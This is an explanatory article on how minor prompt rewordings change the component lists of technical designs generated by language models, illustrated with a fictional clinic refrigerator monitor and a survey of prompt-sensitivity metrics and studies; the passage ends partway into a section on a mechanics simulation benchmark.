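# How small prompt changes alter multi-part technical designs generated by language models

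## What a multi-part specification is and what counts as a small prompt change

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting which small piece of text is likely to come next. Engineers use these models to draft technical designs for circuit boards, software systems, cloud services and other systems. The engineer gives the model a prompt, the text it responds to, which includes a specification of what the finished system must do and under what conditions. A multi-part specification is one that no single part can satisfy, so the model replies with a list of parts and a description of how they connect.

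An engineer who asks a language model for a design rarely stops at the first draft. The engineer tidies the prompt's wording, mentions a fact about the site, adds a line about security, and asks again. The new design may then lack a part that the old one had, even though the edit did not appear to change the requirements. Researchers use the term prompt sensitivity for large changes in output that follow from minor changes in a prompt. Most of what they know about it comes from tasks with short answers, which are a different kind of output from a design.

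### How a model turns a prompt into text

Language models read and write text in tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or single characters. Anthropic's *Glossary* gives an average of about 3.5 English characters per token for Claude, the company's model family. At each step, the model computes a score for every token that could come next and converts the scores into probabilities. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling. It adds the token to the text and repeats the process with the longer text as input.

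A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. According to the University of New Mexico's *LLM literacy series*, the software divides every score by the temperature, raises the constant e to the power of each result, and divides each of these numbers by their sum. Lowering the temperature widens the gaps between scores, and raising it narrows them.

An example with invented numbers shows why this matters for design. Suppose a model is choosing a power supply and has only two options, a battery with a score of 2 and a mains adapter with a score of 1. At temperature 1, it chooses the battery in 73% of runs, and at temperature 0.2 in more than 99%. Now suppose that adding one sentence to the prompt swaps the two scores. At temperature 0.2, the model now chooses the battery in fewer than 1% of runs. An engineer who reruns a prompt ten times and gets ten identical designs has learned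 very little about what a reworded prompt would give.

Real models behave this way on at least one task whose output is a set. *When Stability Fails* (2026) gave models identical gene-activity data and asked for a ranked list of twenty genes. The overlap between the lists from two similar wordings of the request ranged from nearly complete to minimal, depending on the model. The lists differed between wordings even where each wording on its own gave highly stable lists.

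Even at temperature 0, where the software always takes the highest-scoring token, Anthropic warns that identical inputs may still produce different outputs. Some models don't allow that setting. Anthropic's developer documentation says Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 return an error for any temperature other than the default. An engineer therefore has to allow for run-to-run variation, meaning differences between outputs from exactly the same prompt and settings, before attributing a changed design to an edit. The wording effect is the difference between two prompts' outputs that remains after that allowance.

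### A refrigerator monitor

The following example is fictional. A clinic wants a monitor for its vaccine refrigerator that raises an alarm during power cuts. An engineer gives a model this specification, and the model returns a design with 12 components:

- a microcontroller (a small computer on a chip), a watchdog timer that restarts it if its program hangs, and a clock
- a temperature sensor, a door sensor and a data logger
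- a battery backup, a charger and a fuse
- a cellular modem, a buzzer and an enclosure

The engineer then adds one sentence, "The clinic has mains power", and asks for the design again. The battery backup disappears.

A component here means any separately identifiable part of a design, and a design's component inventory is the set of its components, with different names for the same part merged. The changed design keeps 11 of the 12 components, but they depend on one another. Without the battery, the charger has nothing to charge, and when the mains fails, the microcontroller stops, along with the sensors, modem and buzzer. The monitor therefore doesn't work during a power cut, which is the one situation the clinic asked about. Removing the door sensor instead would have reduced the inventory by the same amount, but the monitor would still have worked during a power cut.

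Having more parts also makes it harder for the engineer to get a complete design every time. If each of the 12 components appeared in 99% of runs, independently of the others, all 12 would appear together in only about 89% of runs. Real components are not independent (a charger tends to appear or disappear with its battery), so the figure is only an illustration, but small instabilities that would hardly matter in one answer can add up over a parts list.

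### Where prompt sensitivity first came to notice

Researchers first met the problem in classification and question answering, with models much weaker than today's. *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (2017) reported that adding distracting sentences to reading passages cut the average score of sixteen systems from 75% to 36%. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, turned correct answers into wrong ones by changing "What is" to "What's". Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, asked BERT who made Microsoft's DirectX software, and its top answer was Intel when the prompt used "developed by" and Microsoft when it used "created by". Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, moved GPT-3's accuracy on a sentiment task from 54% to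 93% by reordering the examples in the prompt. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, found accuracy gaps of up to 76 percentage points between prompts that differed only in formatting.

Later models show the same effect. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed only the character that separates the worked examples in a prompt. GPT-4o's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, ranged from 33% to 79%. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5*, a review of OpenAI's models by Afridi, Ullah and colleagues (2026), lists prompt sensitivity among the limitations that persist across the generations.

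However, some of the measured effect comes from the scoring. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 versions of each prompt. It scored the answers first by rigid rules and then with a language model that judged whether each answer meant the same as the correct one. For one small model on a set of science questions, accuracy under the rigid rules ranged from 25% to 90% across the versions, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When the language model judged the answers, the standard deviation fell to half a point. The models had often given the right answer in a form that the rules did not cover.

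The same mistake is easy to make with designs. A program that searches for the words "battery backup" will report a loss when the new design contains an "uninterruptible supply module". Treating the two names as the same component prevents this error, and even a lenient judge will not find a battery in a design that lacks one. Stable averages can also hide changes in individual cases. When Hua and colleagues had people grade a sample of the answers, 73% of the questions received the same verdict under all 12 versions. For the remaining quarter or so, at least one wording changed whether the answer was right. Such changes matter to an engineer with a single specification, who can't rely on an average across many designs.

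### Sorting edits by what ought to happen

We can call a changed design a fault only if we have a view of how the prompt change should have affected it. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) applies two kinds of test from software testing to language systems. In an invariance test, the tester changes the input in a way that should leave the output alone. In a directional test, the change should move the output in a known direction, or at least not in the opposite one. For example, swapping one place name for another in a tweet to an airline should not alter a program's estimate of the writer's mood, and adding an insult should not make the estimate more positive. Google's commercial system failed 21% of the place-name tests and 35% of the tests that added negative phrases.

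The table applies the idea to the refrigerator monitor. The ideal designer in the last column is an imaginary engineer who understands the whole specification and changes the parts list only for a reason.

| Kind of edit | Example | Should an ideal designer change the parts list? |
|---|---|---|
| Formatting change | The requirements become a bulleted list | No |
| Paraphrase: a rewording meant to keep every requirement | "electricity outages" replaces "power cuts" | No |
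| Clarification: a statement that makes explicit what the prompt left open or implied | "The clinic has mains power" | Only if the fact creates or removes a need; this one does neither |
| Reminder: a sentence that repeats or stresses an aim without specifying a part | "Remember that the alarm must be reliable" | Only to add or improve something the earlier design neglected |
| Self-evident constraint: an instruction that the earlier successful answer already satisfied | "Include a temperature sensor" | No |
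| New requirement | "The monitor must also record humidity" | Yes: add a humidity sensor and keep whatever is still needed |

Formatting changes are the easiest kind to define because nobody has to judge what the words mean. Sclar and colleagues wrote a formal grammar in which two formats are equivalent if they have the same structure and labels and differ only in details such as capitalization, spacing and the separators between fields.

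Judging whether two prompts mean the same thing takes judgement, and people get it wrong. A text message to a nurse would satisfy "raise an alarm during power cuts" but not "sound an alarm during power cuts", though the two look like paraphrases. A designer who included a buzzer for "sound" and left it out for "raise" might be reading both correctly. In 2018, Ribeiro and colleagues showed experts 20 machine-generated rules for rewording questions about images, and on average the experts accepted fewer than nine as preserving the meaning. It is safer to decide whether two prompts are equivalent before looking at the designs, because a surprising design can tempt people to find a difference in meaning.

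Clarifications are harder to classify because they add information. In its survey of earlier work, *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) separates extraneous information from changes of order, formatting and wording. Whether an added fact should matter depends on the rest of the prompt. A clinic that worries about power cuts must have a supply that can be cut, so the sentence about mains power states what the specification already implied. It shares the word "power" with the requirement but gives no reason to drop the battery. If the engineer had written instead that an emergency generator feeds the refrigerator's outlet, that would have been new information, and a good designer might have chosen a much smaller battery, enough to run the refrigerator while the generator starts. Clarifications can justify a different design in this way whenever a prompt is underspecified, meaning that several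 materially different designs would satisfy it.

A reminder can justify adding parts to a design but rarely removing them. For example, stressing reliability could justify a second temperature sensor, but hardly the removal of the watchdog timer. If the prompt adds a self-evident constraint, even an addition is suspect, because the earlier design already complied. If it adds a new requirement, an unchanged parts list is an error unless an existing component can already do the new job.

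The same sentence can fall into different classes in different prompts. If the original specification had left the power source open and the first design had included a solar panel, "The clinic has mains power" would be a good reason to drop the panel. Experiments on shorter tasks also provide evidence against relying on any fixed list of harmful phrases. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026), a master's thesis that tested four models, found that the pairing of a particular phrasing with a particular example accounted for 54% of the variability within examples on average. A single phrasing was rarely the best or the worst everywhere. The thesis did not test designs, but if they behave similarly, a sentence that did no harm in the last project may do harm in the next.

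### When a changed parts list is a fault

A different parts list may still be good even after an edit that should change nothing. A reader can judge this by looking at the requirement behind each missing component.

Sometimes a prompt change removes the requirement that a part was there to meet. If the engineer adds that the clinic will power the monitor from its own battery room, guaranteed for longer than any expected outage, then dropping the monitor's battery and charger is justified. A designer who kept both parts would have to explain the expense.

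In other cases the requirement remains but is met in a different way. Many microcontrollers contain a watchdog timer and a clock, so a second design might list 10 components instead of 12 without losing any function. A long-life replaceable battery could likewise replace the rechargeable one and its charger. These changes are acceptable even if they are unrelated to the edit, because either design would have been a fair answer to the original prompt. The same applies to removing optional extras such as the door sensor, which the clinic never asked for. If an engineer thinks the sensor should have stayed, the specification is missing a requirement.

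The battery's disappearance after "The clinic has mains power" is an unwanted omission, because the alarm must still work during power cuts and nothing in the new design can power it then. The omission is also silent if the output doesn't mention it. A note that the battery was removed because the clinic has mains power would not fix the design, but the engineer would probably catch the mistake. Without the note, the engineer has to notice that a list of 11 plausible parts used to have 12.

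In all these cases, the new design should be judged against the specification rather than the earlier design. The earlier design may have lacked something, such as a way to test the battery, and an edit to the prompt may happen to add it. Comparing the two component lists would count that improvement and the loss of the battery each as one changed component.

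## How to measure whether a prompt edit changed the components

If an engineer runs the refrigerator prompt once before an edit and once after it, the two designs might have differed even without the edit. For example, if the model includes a battery backup in 90% of its designs for the original prompt, then 18% of the time, only one of two designs from that prompt will have the battery. To learn what the edit did, the engineer has to compare a batch of designs from each prompt.

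### From prompts to inventories

The comparison takes six steps.

1. Fix the model version and settings. These include the temperature, any reasoning setting and the limit on output length, which must be high enough for the longest design. A design that stops halfway loses parts for a reason unrelated to the edit.
2. Run each prompt many times. Start each run in a new conversation and alternate between the two prompts, so that any change on the provider's side affects both.
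3. Extract a component inventory from each design. Whoever lists the parts should not know which prompt the design came from.
4. Merge synonyms, using the same rules for both batches. A watchdog timer built into the microcontroller, for example, still counts as a watchdog timer.
5. Compare inclusion rates. A component's inclusion rate is the share of repeated runs of one prompt in which it appears.
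6. Compare the relations between parts, such as which part powers or controls which.

Everything except the edit has to stay the same. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) lists what prompt variants must share to be comparable: the task, any inserted content, the answer format, the reasoning level and the scoring method. If an engineer adds a sentence about mains power and also asks for a table instead of a list, and the battery disappears from the design, the engineer can't tell which change removed it.

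The same paper distinguishes errors that shrink with repetition from those that don't. More runs give a better estimate of what one model does at one temperature, but no information about other models or temperatures, so a result needs a separate check before anyone relies on it in a different setup.

### Comparing two parts lists

The simplest score for comparing two inventories is the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of parts that appear in both divided by the number that appear in at least one. If one inventory has 10 parts, the other has 9 and they share 8, there are 11 different parts, and the score is 8/11, or 0.73. The score ranges from 0 for inventories with no parts in common to 1 for identical inventories.

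To compare two batches of designs, the engineer averages the similarity score over pairs from the same prompt, then over pairs with one design from each prompt. Suppose designs from the original prompt have an average similarity of 0.85 with one another. If their average similarity with designs from the edited prompt is 0.84, the edit probably had little effect on the components. If it is 0.70, the edit probably changed them.

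The score treats all parts alike, so a 12-part monitor that loses its battery scores 11/12, or 0.92, the same as one that loses its door sensor. A related score, the overlap coefficient, is worse for this purpose because it divides the number of shared parts by the length of the shorter list. It gives the monitor without a battery a perfect score of 11/11.

Precision and recall compare a generated design with an expert's reference design. Precision is the share of generated parts that are in the reference, and recall is the share of reference parts that the generated design includes. Suppose the expert's monitor has the original 12 parts and a button for testing the battery. The design without a battery backup then has a precision of 11/11 and a recall of 11/13, or 0.85. Omissions lower recall, and unnecessary parts lower precision. The expert's design is only one of several good ones, so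 a long-life replaceable battery would count as an error unless the expert had listed it as an acceptable alternative.

None of these scores measures how the parts connect. Suppose a new design has all 12 components but powers the buzzer directly from the mains. Its inventory matches the original exactly, but the buzzer is silent during a power cut. The engineer can catch this by turning each design into a graph, with a point for every component and a labelled line for every connection. Graph matching pairs the points of the two graphs so that as many lines as possible coincide. When the component names already agree, the pairing is obvious, and the engineer can calculate a Jaccard similarity for the connections. If each design has 14 connections and only the buzzer's power supply differs, they share 13 of 15 distinct connections, a similarity of 0.87.

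When two designs use different names for their parts, the connections help match them. A part that takes energy from the charger and supplies the microcontroller is probably the battery. Software can also find the smallest number of additions, deletions and substitutions that would turn one graph into the other. An exact count is very slow for large graphs but manageable for a dozen parts. Existing measures for generated designs include the UML Stability Index, for software diagrams, and the MecEng graph comparison.

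### Testing whether the battery became rarer

The following results are invented. The engineer runs the refrigerator prompt 20 times without the sentence "The clinic has mains power" and 20 times with it. The table gives the results for four of the 12 components.

| Component | Designs before the edit | Designs after the edit | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery backup | 18 of 20 | 11 of 20 | 0.03 |
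| Charger | 17 of 20 | 11 of 20 | 0.08 |
| Door sensor | 13 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 0.52 |
| Temperature sensor | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 1.00 |

The p-values come from Fisher's exact test. The battery backup appears in 29 of the 40 designs. If the edit had no effect, the split of those 29 between the two batches is due to chance. The p-value is the probability, under that assumption, of a split at least as uneven as 18 and 11, in either direction.

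The battery's p-value is below 0.05, which many researchers treat as evidence of an effect. But the engineer is testing 12 components, and 12 independent tests at that threshold have up to a 46% chance of producing at least one false alarm. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/12, or about 0.004, and the battery's p-value is above that. With 20 runs of each prompt, the number of designs that include a battery would have had to fall from 18 to 8 to meet the corrected threshold.

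That failure doesn't show that the sentence is harmless. The battery's inclusion rate fell by 35 percentage points, and a true fall of about 10 to 60 points would fit the data. The batches are too small for 12 tests. At the same rates, 60 runs of each prompt would include the battery in 54 designs before the edit and 33 after, giving a p-value of about 0.00003, far below the corrected threshold.

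The engineer could use fewer runs by deciding in advance to test only the battery, since the alarm depends on it. The ordinary threshold of 0.05 would then apply, and 20 runs would have been enough. If the engineer chose the battery after seeing the table, it would have to be tested again on a fresh batch of runs, because any part can look unusual once someone has searched for the largest change.

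### Separating the wording from chance

Fisher's test measures the strength of the evidence for an effect. The engineer can also use a variance decomposition to estimate how much of the variation between designs comes from the wording and how much would occur anyway.

Score each design 1 if it has a battery backup and 0 if it doesn't. The variance of such scores is the inclusion rate multiplied by one minus the inclusion rate. Over all 40 designs the rate is 0.725, so the total variance is 0.725 × 0.275, or 0.199. Within the original prompt's batch it is 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.090, and within the edited prompt's batch it is 0.55 × 0.45, or 0.248. The average of those two, 0.169, is run-to-run variation. The remaining 0.031 is the difference between the prompts, about 15% of the total. (The true share is probably a little lower, since chance alone makes two small batches differ slightly.)

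The edit raised the rate of designs without a battery from 10% to 45%, but it accounts for only 15% of the total variation. This share is low because designs from the edited prompt vary so much from run to run. An engineer should therefore report the change in the rate alongside the share.

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, applied a similar decomposition to standard tests of language models. They altered the questions in ways meant to preserve the meaning, by adding typos, extra spaces, quotation marks or emotional phrases, or by paraphrasing. They then scored each answer as right or wrong. Their full formula splits the variance of these scores into three parts:

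- the difficulty of the questions, meaning how much the average score differs from one question to another
- sensitivity to the prompt, meaning how much the average score for one question differs between versions of it
- run-to-run variation, meaning how much the score differs when the model answers exactly the same version again

Brittleness is the prompt's share of the total variation in whether a model's answers are correct. If a model gets the same half of the questions right under every version of the prompt and the other half wrong, its brittleness is 0. If it gets every question right under half the versions and wrong under the rest, its brittleness is 1.

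Brittleness, the share of variance caused by prompt changes, was roughly half for most of the open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, and above a quarter for the commercial models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Prompt changes accounted for more than half of the variance on MMLU and GPQA, a set of hard science questions, but question difficulty accounted for more than prompt changes did on four other multiple-choice tests.

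These figures are upper limits on the effect of the prompt. Romanou and colleagues ran each version of each question only once, so they could not measure run-to-run variation, and any such variation was counted in the prompt's share. They reduced the problem by running Claude at temperature 0. If an engineer ran each refrigerator prompt only once without this precaution, any difference between the two designs would look like an effect of the wording.

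The kind of edit also matters. The most damaging type of word-level change, a category that includes typos and extra spaces, lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by an average of 6.5 percentage points, while the most damaging type of paraphrase lowered it by 0.4. For the six open-weight models, the worst type of paraphrase lowered accuracy by at most 1.2 points. GPT-5, run with minimal reasoning, was the exception, losing 5.7 points. An engineer's deliberate edits are more like paraphrases than scattered typos, so a brittleness of one half probably overstates the risk to a design. However, a small average loss can hide individual reversals.

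Romanou and colleagues extended the tests to code and found that word-level changes to the prompt cut Qwen-32B's success rate on a set of programming problems from 37% to under 1%, largely because models copied the prompt's broken words into their code. A variable called "number" became "numbe r", and the program would not run. In a design, the same copying would produce misspelled part names, which the engineer would have to merge with the correct ones.

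A company that wants to know how its model handles edits in general needs to test many specifications, and the choice of specifications adds uncertainty. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls this data noise, and calls the variation between repeated answers prediction noise. The total noise is the sum of the two. Repeated runs show how large the prediction noise is, and averaging over them reduces it, but doesn't reduce the data noise. Pairing the edited and unedited designs for each specification does reduce the data noise, because differences between easy and hard specifications largely cancel out. In some of the paper's examples, pairing makes it possible to detect effects several times smaller than an unpaired comparison could.

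### What existing measures miss in a design

Researchers have proposed several general measures of prompt sensitivity. They made them for short answers, ordinary text or code, and each has a gap when the output is a set of parts. (SustainScore, a measure for self-evident constraints, addresses a narrower question.)

Errica, Siracusano and colleagues (2024), in *What Did I Do Wrong?*, defined two measures for tasks in which a model sorts texts into categories. To measure sensitivity, they reword the instructions many times, average the probability of each category over the rewordings, and calculate the entropy of those averages, which measures how evenly the probability is spread across the categories. They divide by the highest possible entropy, so 0 means that every rewording gives the same category and 1 means that all categories are equally common. The calculation doesn't require knowing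 the correct answers. With 30 rewordings at temperature 0, Llama 3 scored 0.157 on deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Adding a detailed description of each category raised its sensitivity to 0.213, and adding one example of each lowered it to 0.048.

An engineer could treat "battery" and "no battery" as two categories. The average inclusion rate in the invented data is 0.725, which gives a sensitivity of 0.85. But two prompts that each led to a battery in 72.5% of runs would also give 0.85, even though the wording made no difference. Averaging over the prompts mixes the effect of wording with run-to-run variation. Errica and colleagues largely avoided this by using temperature 0, a setting that not every model allows.

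Errica and colleagues' other measure, consistency, shows whether rewordings affect similar inputs in similar ways. To calculate it, they take two texts of the same category, add up the absolute differences between their category probabilities, halve the sum and subtract it from 1. If an edit removed the battery from the designs for both a vaccine monitor and a blood-bank monitor, consistency would be high, and the researchers would advise working on the prompt. If it removed the battery from only one design, they would suspect the model.

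*POSIX* (Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues, 2024) compares the model's probabilities instead of its finished answers. It takes an answer the model gave to one prompt and calculates how probable that exact text would be under a reworded prompt. The POSIX score is the absolute value of the logarithm of the ratio between the two prompts' probabilities, divided by the number of tokens in the answer and averaged over all pairs of prompts. The score can therefore register a change even when both prompts produce the same answer, so an engineer could use it to spot a part that is close to disappearing. Chatterjee and colleagues tested eight open models of about seven or eight billion parameters, which is small by current standards. On multiple-choice questions, changes to the prompt's template mattered most. On open-ended requests, which are more like design, paraphrases mattered most for six of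 the eight models.

Dividing by length is a problem for a parts list. Suppose a design runs to 1,000 tokens and an edit cuts the probability of the battery's line from 90% to 5%. If nothing else changes, the score rises by only about 0.003. Dozens of harmless changes in phrasing could add more. POSIX also requires token probabilities, which providers don't always supply.

Some designs come as code, such as a file that defines a set of cloud services. In *Measuring LLM Code Generation Stability via Structural Entropy*, Song, Sun and colleagues (2025) had models write five programs for each prompt. Their software turned each program into a syntax tree, a diagram of how its statements and expressions nest, and cut the trees into small fragments. Two scores, neither of which requires a reference program, compare how often each fragment occurs in a pair of programs. One treats the two programs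 symmetrically, and the other falls sharply when a fragment common in one program is missing from the other.

These scores measure how similar the code looks, not what it does. Qwen-2.5-Coder's Python programs scored 0.92 out of 1 on the symmetrical measure, yet a single program passed the tests 37% of the time and at least one of five passed 52% of the time. So on some tasks, some of the programs worked and others didn't. A version of the measure that ignores names would be especially risky for designs, because replacing a backup database with a web server might not change the score at all if the code defines both in the same form.

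### Making paraphrases and checking them

An experiment on paraphrases needs rewordings that keep the meaning, but replacing words automatically may change it. Paul, Zhu and Bayley (2026) used this method in *Micro Operational Robustness of LLMs on Code Generation*. For each word in a programming task, their software looked up the closest words in GloVe, a model that places words near each other if they occur in similar contexts. It replaced one word, then two, and so on, and ranked the results by similarity to the original. It then gave them to a language model in that order until the model wrote a program that behaved differently from its first one.

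To decide whether two programs behaved differently, the software generated tests from each and ran both programs on all the tests. Tests from the first program show what the second leaves out (a recall failure), and tests from the second show what it adds (a precision failure).

On 900 Java tasks, the models typically failed after two or three words were changed. They failed after fewer changes on more complex tasks, which would be a concern for multi-part designs if the result applied to them too. But some of the changes altered the meaning of the prompt, because words that occur in similar contexts often differ in meaning. One "paraphrase" of a request to replace a specified character with another asked the model to replace "a specified protagonist while another character". Others changed "another character" to "a character", which allows a different program. Paul and colleagues kept such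 errors on purpose because users make mistakes too, so the experiment measures tolerance of faulty prompts more than sensitivity to harmless changes.

The search also tried each wording once and stopped at the first difference. If the models produced a different program by chance in 5% of runs, a search of 14 wordings would have about an even chance of finding a "failure" unrelated to the wording. The four models, Gemini Pro 1.0, Codex, Llama 2 and Falcon, are also long out of date.

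Other researchers use a language model to write the paraphrases, then check the results. Romanou and colleagues used GPT-4o, and about 98% of the ratings from three experts fell in the top two grades of a five-point scale. For typos and other word-level changes, they counted a new version as equivalent if it had the same correct answer and kept the information needed to find it. A model judge found only five failures in 2,400 cases. Splitting the phrase "greater than", for example, could change the logic of a question. Romanou and colleagues also warn that a model's paraphrase may be easier for models to process than the original, so the test could understate the effect of human rewording.

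A design specification has no single correct answer, so that definition of equivalence doesn't carry over directly. For a stricter check, reviewers could look for a design that satisfies one wording but not the other, which would distinguish "sound an alarm" from "raise an alarm". A numerical similarity score can't replace this check, because "The clinic has mains power" and "The clinic has no mains power" differ by one word but call for different monitors.

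### Model judges depend on their prompts too

Reading 120 designs by hand is slow, so engineers often use a language model to extract the inventories or match names that refer to the same part. That model's output can also change with the wording of its prompt.

In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) measured how much paraphrasing a grading prompt changed the judgments of five models. The models graded conversations, answers and other texts at a temperature close to 0, each using an original prompt and four paraphrases. The researchers measured agreement with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.89 when the models graded the same texts five times with one prompt, but 0.24 across the paraphrases. The paper's breakdown by model and type of judgment gives an average of 0.40 across the paraphrases,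 so the size of the drop depends on how one combines the results. Ten people given the same paraphrased instructions reached 0.80.

Part of the fall may come from real differences between the prompts. Other reviewers rated whether two versions asked for the same task, and the average was 76 out of 100, which is high but leaves room for doubt. Randomness can cause a similar fall. Repeating a single prompt at a temperature of 0.7 gave a kappa of only 0.39.

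Across the paraphrases, kappa averaged 0.69 when the models judged whether evidence supported an answer, and 0.26 when they judged the overall quality of a conversation. If the same pattern holds for designs, "Which part powers the microcontroller when the mains fails?" should give steadier results than "Is this design complete?", because the first question is closer to a judgment about evidence and the second is closer to one about quality.

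A judge with a fixed prompt will still make mistakes, but it will make them on both batches, so they mostly add noise. Changing the judge's prompt between batches, or showing the judge the edited specification, is riskier. A judge shown "The clinic has mains power" could drop the battery from its list of necessary parts for the same reason the designing model did, and then report that nothing is missing. A person should also check a sample of the inventories from each batch.

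Subasic and colleagues suggest using several judge prompts and keeping a verdict only when more than half of them agree. On one dataset, this raised the correlation with human scores to 0.63, compared with 0.54 for a plain average. However, the rule excludes cases without a majority, which are probably the hardest, and only about 59% of judgments on multi-point scales reached one. The researchers also did not test whether running one prompt several times would help as much.

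### Stable designs can be consistently wrong

Comparing inclusion rates across repeated runs can't identify a component that is missing both before and after the edit, so the engineer also has to check the designs against the specification or a reference design. For example, if the battery backup is missing from all 20 designs before the edit and all 20 after it, the inclusion rates match and the wording effect is zero, but every monitor fails in a power cut.

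*When Stability Fails*, the study of gene lists, provides evidence that models do behave this way. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 each answered every prompt ten times at temperature 0. One task was to pick out the genes in a table for which a statistical measure lay between 0.05 and 0.10. The correct list had 35 genes. The models' answers barely changed from run to run, but their Jaccard similarity with the correct list was 0.47 for GPT-5.2, 0.28 for Gemini and 0 for Claude. Gemini's overlap coefficient was 1.00. The two scores imply that Gemini listed about 125 genes, including all 35 correct ones, so the overlap coefficient did not reflect the roughly 90 wrong ones. In another task, Claude returned 20 gene names in every run that were not in the table.

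A ranking task in the same study is weaker evidence. GPT-5.2 chose the same 20 genes in all ten runs, and only five of them were on the reference list. But the reference ranked genes by statistical significance alone, while the prompt specified both significance and effect size, so a model could have followed the prompt and still scored badly.

The comparison of two wordings has a similar flaw. The first prompt asked the models to use both significance and effect size, and the second told them to rank mainly by effect size and use significance only to break ties. GPT-5.2 kept 17 of its 20 genes, Gemini kept 3 and Claude kept all 20. Since the second prompt contained a new instruction, Gemini may have been right to change most of its list, and Claude may have been wrong to change nothing.

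## How much generated designs vary with wording and between runs

The most direct evidence about how wording affects whole designs comes from software diagrams. Iftikhar and Rausch (2026), in *Reliability of Large Language Models for Design Synthesis*, asked three models for class diagrams, using three wordings of each task and ten runs of each wording. Class diagrams are part of the Unified Modeling Language (UML), a standard set of diagrams that software engineers use to plan programs. The components of a class diagram are classes, the kinds of thing a program keeps track of, and the diagram shows how they are related. In a hospital system, one class might represent patients and another bills, with a line to show that every bill belongs to a patient.

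### Class diagrams from three wordings

Iftikhar and Rausch gave two design tasks, a hospital billing system and a more complex network of weather sensors, to GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash at a temperature of 0.5. They worded each task in three ways and tried each wording alone, with a list of design rules, and with the rules plus five examples that each paired a poor design with a better one. Ten runs of each combination produced 540 diagrams.

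A doctoral student drew a reference design for each task, and a second expert reviewed it. The researchers compared the generated diagrams with the reference by hand and calculated precision, recall and F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. F1 is 1 when a diagram has every reference class and no others, and 0 when it has none of them.

The table gives the average F1 for concrete classes, such as "rain gauge", when the models were given only the task. Abstract classes, such as "sensor", group the concrete ones. The last column gives the Stability Index for the same method.

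| Model | Hospital billing: wordings 1, 2, 3 | Weather sensors: wordings 1, 2, 3 | Stability Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.44, 0.44, 0 | 0.63, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.40, 0.40, 0.40 | 0.29, 0.29, 0.29 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.26, 0.11, 0.15 | 0.905 |

Wording affected Claude's diagrams the most. The weather reference has nine concrete classes, and Claude's average recall was equivalent to six of them under one wording and one under each of the others. In the hospital task, one wording led to diagrams with none of the reference's concrete classes. Chance is unlikely to explain these differences, because Iftikhar and Rausch found that Claude gave very similar diagrams each time it received the same wording. Wording also affected smaller features. Claude's hospital diagrams kept the data inside each class private under two wordings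 but not under the other.

GPT-4o mini had the same scores under all three wordings, whichever method the researchers used. The number of classes and relationships in Gemini's diagrams varied both between wordings and between runs.

However, Gemini's hospital scores look like a mistake. Its recall was 0.50 and its precision was under 0.03. The reference has about six concrete classes, so a single diagram with those scores would need well over a hundred. Ten diagrams of about 12 classes each would give the same precision if someone added up the classes from all ten runs but counted the correct ones only once. Another of Gemini's F1 scores doesn't match the precision and recall printed beside it.

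### What the Stability Index leaves out

Iftikhar and Rausch summarize the variation in one number:

SI = 1 / (1 + variance between wordings + variance between runs)

An index of 1 means no variation, and larger variances bring it closer to 0. Claude's 0.77 corresponds to a total variance of about 0.30, and Gemini's 0.905 to about 0.10. The formula adds the variance from wording to the variance from chance, which a variance decomposition keeps separate, so an engineer can't tell from the index alone which of the two made the diagrams differ.

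The ranking is also puzzling because the researchers single out Gemini for its variability in their discussion, yet Claude has the lowest index. They don't specify which score the variances come from, so readers can't check the calculation.

Whatever score was used, the formula can give an index near 1 even when scores vary widely with wording. Claude's three weather scores (0.63, 0.10 and 0.10) give an index of 0.94 if we assume no variation between runs. When Claude also received the rules and examples, its reported index was 1.00, although its weather scores still ranged from 0.38 to 0.53 depending on the wording. Those scores give an index of 0.996, which rounds to 1.00.

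A model can also have a perfect index and still produce bad designs. GPT-4o mini scored 1.00 with every method, but none of its weather diagrams contained any of the reference's four abstract classes. When given only the hospital task, neither GPT-4o mini nor Claude produced any relationships that matched the reference. Claude often left out the link between the class that processes a bill and the interchangeable billing rules it should use. None of the models' 270 weather diagrams contained the Observer pattern, in which one part of a program automatically notifies others of a change, such as a new sensor reading.

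The rules and examples helped with some of this. Claude's F1 for hospital relationships rose from 0 to between 0.33 and 0.47, depending on the wording. The rules alone made little difference for most models.

These results show that a paraphrase can change most of the classes in a design, but they do not reliably show how often this happens today. All three models are now old, and two tasks with three wordings each are a small sample. The researchers also do not report checking that each task's three wordings asked for exactly the same system.

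### Simulations from exact descriptions

Newer models were much steadier on a mechanical task. *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (Gerstmayr, Weyrer and colleagues, 2026) presents MecEng, a benchmark in which a model turns the description of a mechanism into a computer simulation. Fifty of its 84 tasks, including pendulums, cranks and simple vehicles, use only point masses and rigid bodies (parts that don't bend). The researchers gave every model each of these 50 tasks with 20 different sets of masses, lengths and other values, for 1,000 tests per model.

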